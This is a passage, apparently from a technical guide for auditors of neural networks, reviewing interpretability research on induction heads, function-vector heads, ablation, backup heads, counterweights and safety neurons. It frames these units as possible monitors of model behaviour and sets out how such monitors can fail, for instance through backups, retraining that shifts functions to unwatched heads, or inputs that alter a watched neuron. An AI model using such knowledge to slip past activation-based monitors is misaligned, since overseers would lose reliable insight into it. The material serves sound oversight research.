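| Both appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
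| Removing the heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Heads that match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Explaining the mechanism from the weights | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similarity of small and large models | None | None | Analogy only |

The first line of evidence comes from watching models train. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. But something else could have caused both. For instance, models might gain a general ability to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. The researchers also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so they couldn't time the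 changes precisely.

For the second line, they changed the architecture so that each token's key became a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

$$k'_j = g\,k_j + (1-g)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $g$ between 0 and 1 for each head. A single head can then match on the previous token without help from an earlier head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the missing information about the previous token was what held one-layer models back.

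The third line of evidence is the most direct. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. The result for small models with MLPs is harder to interpret because heads and MLP layers can depend on each other. The researchers didn't remove any heads from their large models, partly because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model.

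Their method could also miss important heads. They removed a head's output but kept the attention weights of all later heads unchanged. A previous-token head matters mainly because it changes those weights, so this test would make it look unimportant even though the mechanism can't work without it.

The fourth line of evidence comes from individual heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also attended to the corresponding words in translations between English, French and German. Another head scored 0.94 and handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. When the model had to produce the number, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. The same head can therefore match exact tokens in one text and abstract categories in another. But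 these are selected examples, and they don't show how much such heads contribute overall.

The fifth line of evidence is the mechanism itself, which the researchers could trace in the weights of very small models. They also saw no plausible alternative source of in-context learning in a two-layer model without MLPs. The sixth is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. Their training curves look alike, so the same mechanism may be responsible for in-context learning in both.

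Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence about large models was circumstantial. In 2022 it was reasonable to expect that induction heads mattered in these models, but there was no direct evidence of how much.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed heads from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured in-context learning differently, through few-shot learning. They gave the model several solved examples of a task and then a new question, and counted how often it answered correctly.

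In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant that the last three letters were the same. The labels have no natural connection to the patterns, so the model has to learn what they mean from the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova took the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%.

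| Model and task | Intact | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, same last three letters | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 68.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, same last three letters | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 69.9 |

Removing about 10 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads caused falls of up to 31.6 percentage points. InternLM2-20B lost up to 18.2 points. When the researchers removed 3% of the heads, the two models' largest falls were 39.8 and 36.0 points.

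They also measured how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with no examples. In a task on recognising subjective sentences, removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads, chosen from its induction heads, reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. The results were less consistent than for the letter patterns. In a hate speech task, for instance, removing induction heads from the same model did no more damage than removing random ones.

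The last column of the table comes from a more specific test, in which Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. This did almost as much damage as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B, and slightly more in InternLM2-20B. The result is good evidence that this attention pattern matters. In the letter tasks, however, the test blocked attention to all earlier labels, line breaks and colons, so a head that used the labels in some other way would also have lost access to them.

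### Function-vector heads as a rival explanation

Other researchers had found a second kind of head, the function-vector (FV) head, that might explain few-shot learning. If a prompt contains pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", an FV head produces a vector that represents the task "give the opposite". Adding such vectors to the model's calculation can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no examples.

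Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify FV heads, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average output of one head. The FV score is the resulting change in the model's output for the right answer $y$:

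$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 13%, for example, the head's score on that prompt is 0.03. Unlike the prefix-matching score, this is a causal measure, because it depends on what happens when the researcher changes the head's output.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and FV scores, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But in most models, the top FV heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high FV scores. Removing induction heads may therefore also damage the FV mechanism.

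Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top heads by each score, including heads that ranked high on both. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing FV heads reduced it even more. They then repeated the experiment but spared any induction head that was also in the top 2% for FV score, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing the remaining FV heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

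### How far the two results conflict

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models |
| Tasks | Letter and word patterns; language classification | 19 varied language tasks |
| Measures | Accuracy; improvement over no examples | Accuracy; token-loss difference |
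| Share of heads removed | 1% and 3% | 1% to 20% |
| Heads with high scores for both | Removed with the others | Spared in the main comparison |

They agree that removing the top induction heads, whatever their other scores, damages few-shot learning more than removing random heads, but they disagree about why. Crosbie and Shutova attribute the damage to the loss of induction, while Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies removed heads that also acted as FV heads. Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure FV scores, so their experiment can't rule this out. Their attention-blocking test can't either, because FV heads may also need to attend to the labels.

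However, overlapping heads may not explain the whole difference. In a model where no head is in the top 2% for both scores, the top 1% of induction heads are the same with or without Yin and Steinhardt's correction. If Llama-3-8B also has no such overlap, the large falls must have another cause. The induction heads might have FV scores just below the cutoff, or the falls might depend on the model or the task.

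The tasks seem a likely reason. In the letter tasks, the right answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", and both words appear in the prompt, so a head can solve the task by attending to a similar earlier example and copying its label. In a task such as giving antonyms, the answer usually hasn't appeared in the prompt, so copying won't produce it. Applying Yin and Steinhardt's correction to the letter tasks would show how much of the damage comes from induction alone.

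The choice of measure explains the apparent conflict with the 2022 results. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most of the larger models, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. The token-loss difference can stay the same even when a model is seriously damaged. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing some heads raises both losses by 0.3, the model is worse, but the difference is still 0.4. If removing other heads raises the losses by 0.1 and 0.3, the difference falls to 0.2.

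Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, when they removed both kinds of head from three models in the 3-billion-parameter class. Beyond the first few tokens, removing FV heads did roughly constant damage throughout a text, while the damage from removing induction heads grew with the length of the text. In all three models, few-shot learning depended more on FV heads and the token-loss difference more on induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

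Kapl and colleagues also showed that the importance of induction heads depends on how developers build the model. They compared three models trained on the same text. One had an ordinary design, another started with four layers and grew by copying groups of layers during training, and the third used one group of layers twice. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the other two models lost more few-shot ability than the ordinary one. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, even if both contain heads with high prefix-matching scores.

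On current evidence, FV heads matter more than induction heads for most few-shot tasks in models with more than about a billion parameters. Induction heads probably matter for tasks that a model can solve by matching and copying, and for predicting later parts of long texts. The 2022 claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning holds up well for small models without MLPs, but not for few-shot learning in larger models.

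### Why a high score doesn't show that a head matters

The prefix-matching score is even less informative about a single head. *Reading Without a Reader* removed only the top induction head from each model and measured the effect on copying. The effect was larger than for random heads in three small models, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models, even though their top heads also had high scores. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head.

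Other heads may do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used GPT-2's weights to find groups of heads that are well placed to pass information to each other. One group contained all five known induction heads, along with two heads known from another task, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Removing the whole group eliminated 94.7% of the model's copying from its prompt. Because the heads were removed together, an auditor can't tell from this result how much any one of the five induction heads contributes.

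The FV label has a different problem. A head can be sensitive to a task without helping the model perform it. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied candidate FV heads in three Pythia models on tasks where the model had to infer a rule from four examples. Wang chose the candidates by how much their contributions depended on the labels in the examples, not by the standard FV score, which favours helpful heads. Some heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

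In one of the six, removing the supporting heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect, so an auditor who only removed them all at once would have concluded that these heads don't matter. The roles also depended on the task. A group of heads that suppressed right answers in one of the rule tasks supported them in a task that required antonyms.

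### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training, at eight points in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and FV heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended with high FV scores had started as induction heads. In the example they plot, a head's induction score is high early in training, then declines as its FV score rises. They found no FV head that became an induction head.

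They suggest two explanations. The first is that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the FV mechanism, which then replaces it because it works better. The second is that these heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided between the two. If the second were right, FV heads without much induction ability should be less important. But removing those heads still caused large losses in accuracy, which favours the first explanation. The first doesn't explain every case, though, since some FV heads never had high induction scores.

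An auditor needs to know which of the two possibilities is true of a given head. If the head has stopped matching repeated text, an alarm based on it will miss repetition. If it does both jobs, the alarm may still detect some repetition but will be less reliable.

Labels can also become correct later in training. In the growing model that Kapl and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads were copies or later versions of two early heads that already had high scores. The other two came from early heads with low scores. Adding layers disrupted prefix matching, which recovered after further training. An auditor who scored the heads just after layers were added would have underestimated them.

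### What an auditor can infer from an active induction head

An auditor could use an induction head as an alarm by recording its attention weight on the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. A high weight is good evidence that the head has matched the current text with something earlier in the prompt, but it doesn't show why the text is repeating. The head could be active when a model copies a password from a confidential document, but also when a contract repeats a company's name or a poem repeats a line.

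A match doesn't show that the text will continue in the same way, either. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed, their models got worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they predicted "Dursley" again. An alarm for repeated names would probably go off just before the name changed.

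To detect exact repetition, an auditor would do better with an ordinary program that compares the tokens directly, because it finds every repeat and doesn't need the model's activations. An induction head could be more useful for inexact matches, such as when a model translates a confidential document instead of copying it. But the prefix-matching score measures only exact matches of random tokens, so the auditor would have to test the head on translations separately.

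A model may still be copying when an induction head is inactive, because other heads can copy too. After further training, the auditor can recalculate the head's prefix-matching score with very little compute, using only a few passes over random tokens. If the score has changed, the alarm probably needs a new threshold or a different head. Even if it hasn't, the auditor needs to repeat the ablations, because the model may have come to rely on other heads.

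## Testing whether a unit does its work alone

Ablation looks like the obvious way to find out whether a behaviour depends on a unit. But removing a unit also changes the input to every later component, and their responses can hide the unit's role or exaggerate it. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 4 points, and two units, A and B, account for the whole lead:

| Relationship between A and B | Damage from removing A | Damage from removing B | Damage from removing both |
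|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: either can supply all 4 points | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum: each supplies 2 points | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chain: B passes on what A computes | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If unit B is a backup for unit A, removing A alone changes nothing, even if A normally produces the behaviour by itself. If A and B form a chain, removing A destroys the behaviour, although A can't produce it without B. An auditor can distinguish these cases by removing each unit separately and then both together. Removing both does more damage than the two separate removals combined if B is a backup, the same amount if the units' contributions add, and less if they form a chain. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if the effect of removing one attention head depends on whether another is present, importance belongs to the combination and not to either head.

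### Selective neurons and removable heads

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether image classifiers depend most on the neurons that are easiest to interpret. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

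Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error rose. (In the convolutional networks, a unit meant the same neuron at every position in the image.)

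In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was near zero (0.095). In a network trained on small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that correlation came from the early layers. DeepMind (2018) summarised the result for general readers as showing that "cat neurons" may be more interpretable but aren't more important.

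This is weaker evidence against single-unit alarms than it may sound. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for classes, not for features. A unit that responds only to curves would score low on their measure because curves occur in most classes of image. They also averaged the damage over all classes. If a unit matters for only one of ten equally common classes, getting every image in that class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. An auditor should therefore measure the damage to the behaviour the unit is supposed to support. A unit may still be an accurate detector even if the network could do without it.

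Morcos and colleagues also suggested that training could produce backups through dropout, a method that randomly silences a share of the units at each step. A network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several units, but it only needs enough copies to survive the share that dropout removes. The researchers trained networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, and these lost little training accuracy until the researchers removed more than that share of units. Past that point, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated much faster than networks trained on real ones.

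Most attention heads also seem dispensable when removed one at a time. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed single heads in a model that translates English into French. They measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The part of the model that processes the English sentence has 96 heads. Removing a head changed the score significantly for only eight of them, and in four of those eight cases the score improved.

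The effects of removing single heads can't be added together to predict the effect of removing many. Their sum implies that removing all 96 heads would raise the score by about 2.6 points from 36, but when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of them together, the score fell to about 30. They could remove only about 20% of all the heads in the model before quality dropped sharply, and about 40% in a version of BERT.

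Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share. Removing 38 of 48 heads from an English-Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU points. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. The part of the model containing these heads could adapt during this training, and some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the model needs after retraining, but not how many it used before. It also shows that further training can move a function to a head that nobody is monitoring. Heads with recognisable functions were the last to be removed, which is somewhat encouraging for auditors.

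*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an artificial task with a known number of hidden features. If a model has $H$ heads and the task has $F$ features, about $H - F$ heads can be removed. With eight heads and two features, about six can be removed, but the model then needs both remaining heads, so whether a head can be removed depends on which others are still there.

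### When the heads that look relevant matter least

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention weights matched a database of known regulatory relationships between genes, then zeroed groups of heads and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes respond when biologists suppress another gene.

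| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 "regulatory" heads | 0.703 |
| Top 50 "regulatory" heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 heads | 0.706 |

Only the last two rows differ significantly from the intact model. The heads that looked regulatory apparently mattered less in this test than random ones. Kendiukhov also checked that the ablations had worked, and found that removing the regulatory heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as removing a similar number of random heads.

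The differences in AUROC are tiny, though, and where the scores were measured may explain part of the result. The baseline of 0.704 matches the score for attention in layer 13, and removing every head in layer 14 left it at 0.704. If all the scores came from layer 13, removing heads in later layers could not have changed them. Kendiukhov found regulatory information mainly in the late layers, so the test could have missed the effects of many top-ranked heads. An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring effects at the model's final output.

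### Three name movers and eight backups

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of such sentences and traced this preference to a circuit of 26 heads.

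Some of these heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that information to steer later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the score of "Mary". Because some heads depend on the output of earlier ones, removing the heads that steer attention damages the answer even though they don't copy the name.

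The name movers seem to have a simple explanation. Wang and colleagues computed each one's output as if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. An auditor might expect the model to fail without them.

In the sentences tested by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the intact model favours the right name by an average margin of 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowers this by only 0.28, to 2.29. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified as backups, make up for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately, which is the pattern for backups in the first table. Researchers use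 the term "self-repair" for this partial survival of a behaviour after an ablation.

An auditor who watched only the three name movers could therefore see no activity while the model still gave the right name. The small drop in the margin would also wrongly suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

### Finding backups by removing the unit first

Gong and colleagues propose a method for finding backups, conditional co-ablation, that measures each candidate twice. The auditor supplies a set of units $S$, such as the three name movers. The method then removes each other head $u$, once with $S$ present and once with $S$ gone. If $z$ stands for the model's scores for all possible next tokens, the two effects are

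$$\delta z_u = z_{\text{intact}} - z_{\text{without } u} \qquad\qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_{\text{without } S} - z_{\text{without } S \text{ and } u}$$

and the method ranks heads by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ turns a list of score changes $v$ into one number. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model:

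$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2 \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Changes to the scores of likely tokens count most, and adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't count, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose one head has an effect of 2.0 whether or not the name movers are present, and another has an effect of 0.1 with them and 0.9 without them. The first head is more important in both conditions, but it scores zero because its effect doesn't change. The second scores 0.8, the increase in its effect, and looks like a backup.

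The subtraction is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the main units are present and 0 when they are gone, let $a$ be the backup's activation, and let $w$ be the change in scores that produces the right answer:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a\,]\,w$$

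In the intact model, $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a$ is. Zeroing the backup therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero. An irrelevant unit with the same activation gives the same results, so no score based on a unit's own activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone can distinguish the two units. When the main units are removed, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a$. The backup then supplies the whole answer, so zeroing it removes the answer.

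Real backups are not completely dormant, so scores from the intact model do slightly better than chance. The best of these scores separated the eight known backups from GPT-2 small's other heads with an AUROC of 0.665. Measuring the heads' effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, and conditional co-ablation gave 0.941. The co-ablation ranking still contains false positives, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Its average precision (the precision at the rank of each real backup, averaged over all eight) was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model score.

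Researchers originally identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and looking for changes, so the list of backups isn't fully independent evidence, and a high AUROC partly shows that two related procedures agree. Two further tests make the result more convincing. In the first, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the name movers in depth, damage caused and size of the change to the output. When they removed the 16 best matches instead of the name movers, the AUROC for finding the backups fell to about 0.40, so the method doesn't simply pick out heads that react to any damage.

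In the other test, they removed the name movers and froze the candidates at their outputs from the intact model, so the candidates could not respond to the removal. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied a lot. The high-scoring heads therefore did much of the repair.

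The effect of LayerNorm could in principle look like self-repair. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so if removing a head shrinks the stream by 10%, everything left in it grows by about 11%. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the divisors at their original values. The known backups retained about 80% of their growth and the AUROC rose to 0.983, which ruled out rescaling as the main cause.

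The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The method's scores agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the method's top induction heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads. It also worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in five of the eight.

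### Counterweights that were active all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after a removal. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the unit in the intact model, and they call such components counterweights. Suppose a unit adds 3 points to the right answer's score and a later neuron, responding to that signal, subtracts 1. If the auditor removes the unit's signal, the later neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 2 points instead of 3. The ablation therefore underestimates what the unit did, even though no other component has taken over its job.

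To test this, they needed to vary how much of a unit's signal they removed. They used pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false, and asked the model for a verdict. If a unit's activation is $a(x)$ on the current statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Setting the unit to any value $v$ then corresponds to a dose

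$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the unit keeps its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value, so its signal is fully inverted.

Zeroing a unit can give almost any dose. Take a neuron with an activation of 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one. On the true statement, $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -4$, so setting it to zero gives

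$$\lambda = \frac{2(2 - 0)}{-4} = -1$$

The auditor meant to delete the signal but has inverted it. If the activations are 4 and 2 instead, then $m = 3$, $\Delta = -2$ and

$$\lambda = \frac{2(3 - 0)}{-2} = -3$$

This overshoots, because the neuron now signals "false" more strongly than the false statement in the pair would make it. Zeroing has the opposite effect on the false statement. It changes nothing in the first example ($\lambda = 1$) and triples the normal signal in the second ($\lambda = 3$).

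Replacing the activation with its average over many statements is usually better because the doses then centre on zero. But a pair can still get a large dose if its two activations are close together. For example, if they are 4 and 3.5 and the overall average is 3, the dose on the first statement is again −3. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. Using the value from a randomly chosen statement gives roughly equal chances of no change and a full inversion.

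No fixed value is the best replacement for a unit's output in every network. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing heads gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that a name belongs in a position but remove which name it is. But Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage than zeros in the image classifiers they studied.

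Using their dose scale, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right verdict, and found an approximately linear law:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes without the unit's signal, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly it responds to that signal. A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$. For example, if both numbers are −0.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, −0.5 at the midpoint and 0 after a full inversion. An auditor who compares only the first and last values sees a 1-point increase that looks like repair. With the intermediate doses, the auditor can see that the component responds gradually as the signal changes, not only after the unit fails.

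The researchers tested 81 later components in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted the line at three doses and used it to predict the response at two doses in between, where it accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation. Sixty-eight components had a reliable slope; 52 of those were counterweights, and the rest passed the signal on. These proportions may not hold for other components, because the researchers chose ones whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. A slightly curved line fitted better than a straight one. The law also failed beyond $\lambda = -1$, so it can't be used to correct the result of an overshooting ablation.

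Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. These included five of the seven backup heads tested. The steepest slope by far belonged to a head that Wang and colleagues had already found to lower the right name's score.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The known backups were already active before any ablation, contributing 0.57 to the margin, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as more name movers were removed. Both facts fit a gradual response. But a negative slope doesn't show that a head opposed the right answer before ablation, because a helpful head can also have one if it helps less while the name movers are active. Ahmad and colleagues accept that dormant backups may exist elsewhere.

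An auditor should look for both, because conditional co-ablation can miss a counterweight. The method measures the size of an effect, not its direction. If a neuron's effect on the answer shrinks from −2 to −0.5 after the ablation, the model gains 1.5 points, but the neuron gets a negative score because its effect is smaller.

### A neuron that carries half of a verdict

The true/false experiments are also some of the strongest evidence that single units can matter in large models. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that reliably supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. They replaced these neurons' activations with their values on the partner statement and measured how far the model's lead for the right verdict fell. Each margin below is the sum of the leads on the true and false statements.

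| Model | Neurons swapped | Margin before | Margin after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

This much influence is remarkable for one neuron among hundreds of thousands, especially as the circuit for subject-verb agreement in a similar Llama model needed about 200 neurons. But it was measured by swapping the right signal for the wrong one. If the margin changes in proportion to how far the neuron is moved, moving the Llama neuron to its midpoint would leave a margin of about 5.7, a loss of only 26%. By that measure, most of the verdict doesn't depend on the neuron.

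How the remaining margin affects a monitor depends on how it is spread across the statements. The swap could halve the margin on every pair, or eliminate it on half the pairs and leave the others unchanged. In the second case, the neuron would be irrelevant to half the verdicts, and an alarm based on it might miss them.

For Llama, the published standard errors support the first possibility. They imply that the margin after the swap had a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points across the 532 pairs. If the swap had affected only half the pairs, the standard deviation would be about 4. With an average of 3.67, the combined margin must have stayed positive for nearly every pair, so the rest of the model usually outweighed the neuron even when its activation pointed to the wrong answer.

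An alarm on this neuron might still work well in ordinary use. The researchers first noticed these neurons because their activations sharply separated true from false statements. But if further training or an adversarial input changed the neuron's activation and little else, the alarm would be wrong while the model continued to give the right verdict. The experiment included only pairs that the model judged correctly, so it doesn't show what the neuron does when the model makes a mistake.

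### A procedure for testing isolation

1. Prepare pairs of inputs that differ only in the property the unit is supposed to carry. Measure the effect at the model's output and keep the result for each pair, because an average can hide inputs on which the unit has no influence.
2. Calculate $\lambda$ before replacing anything. Use the partner's value for a full inversion and the midpoint for a neutral value. An average over many inputs is acceptable for pairs where $\lambda$ stays between −1 and 1.
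3. Confirm that the replacement changed the activations of later components. If it didn't, look for an error before concluding that the unit is idle.
4. Repeat the test on random units from the same layer with similar typical activations. With 19 of these controls, a unit with no special role has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest effect.
5. Keep the unit's signal out and measure every other candidate again. Look for effects that have grown, which suggest backups, and for opposition that has weakened, which suggests counterweights.
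6. Freeze the strongest candidates at their original values. If the behaviour gets worse, their response was helping to preserve it.
7. Add the confirmed backups to the removed set and search again. Stop when the behaviour has gone, or when the search finds no more than it does after the removal of matched random sets.

The search is quick for attention heads. Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B in six minutes on one GPU, using 48 prompts. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so the same search over neurons would take roughly 45 hours, and each further round would add more than 20 hours.

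An auditor can use the model's weights to shorten the list of components to test. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the main neuron writes to the residual stream with the weights that each later component uses to read from the stream. The closer the match, the more strongly the component tended to respond, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The comparison doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight, and it misses influence that travels through attention patterns, so the auditor still has to test the remaining components.

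## Checking that a unit stands for the behaviour under audit

An auditor can know what a unit responds to, what it causes and which units take over when it is disabled, and still be watching the wrong unit. The unit may respond to only some forms of the harm, for example to a dangerous request typed in English but not to the same request in Finnish or in a picture. It may also track something other than the behaviour under audit. Even a unit that recognises every dangerous request is a poor predictor of dangerous answers if the model refuses most of those requests. An auditor will miss both problems if all the requests in the test set take one form and the labels describe only the requests.

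### Harm in words and harm in pictures

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns images into vectors, which a language model processes together with the text tokens. If the language model used the same neurons to recognise harm in images and text, a single monitor on those neurons could detect both. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for such shared neurons in ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

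They searched for safety neurons, which they define as neurons whose activation helps cause the model to refuse a harmful request. (They use "neuron" broadly, to include coordinates of the vectors that attention and MLP layers output, which have no natural axes.) The search had three steps:

1. Screening. They compared activations on harmful requests that the model refused with those on harmless requests that it answered. This cut about a million candidates per model to around 2,000, and the 500 that differed most went on to the next step.
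2. Causal check. They replaced each candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how far the probability of starting with a refusal phrase fell, averaged over 250 harmful requests. They did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool.
3. Repetition. They held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and ran the whole search again, for three rounds in total, to find backups.

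The controls matter because changing almost any neuron moves the output a little. If $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average fall for neuron $n$, and the falls for the controls have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the test uses

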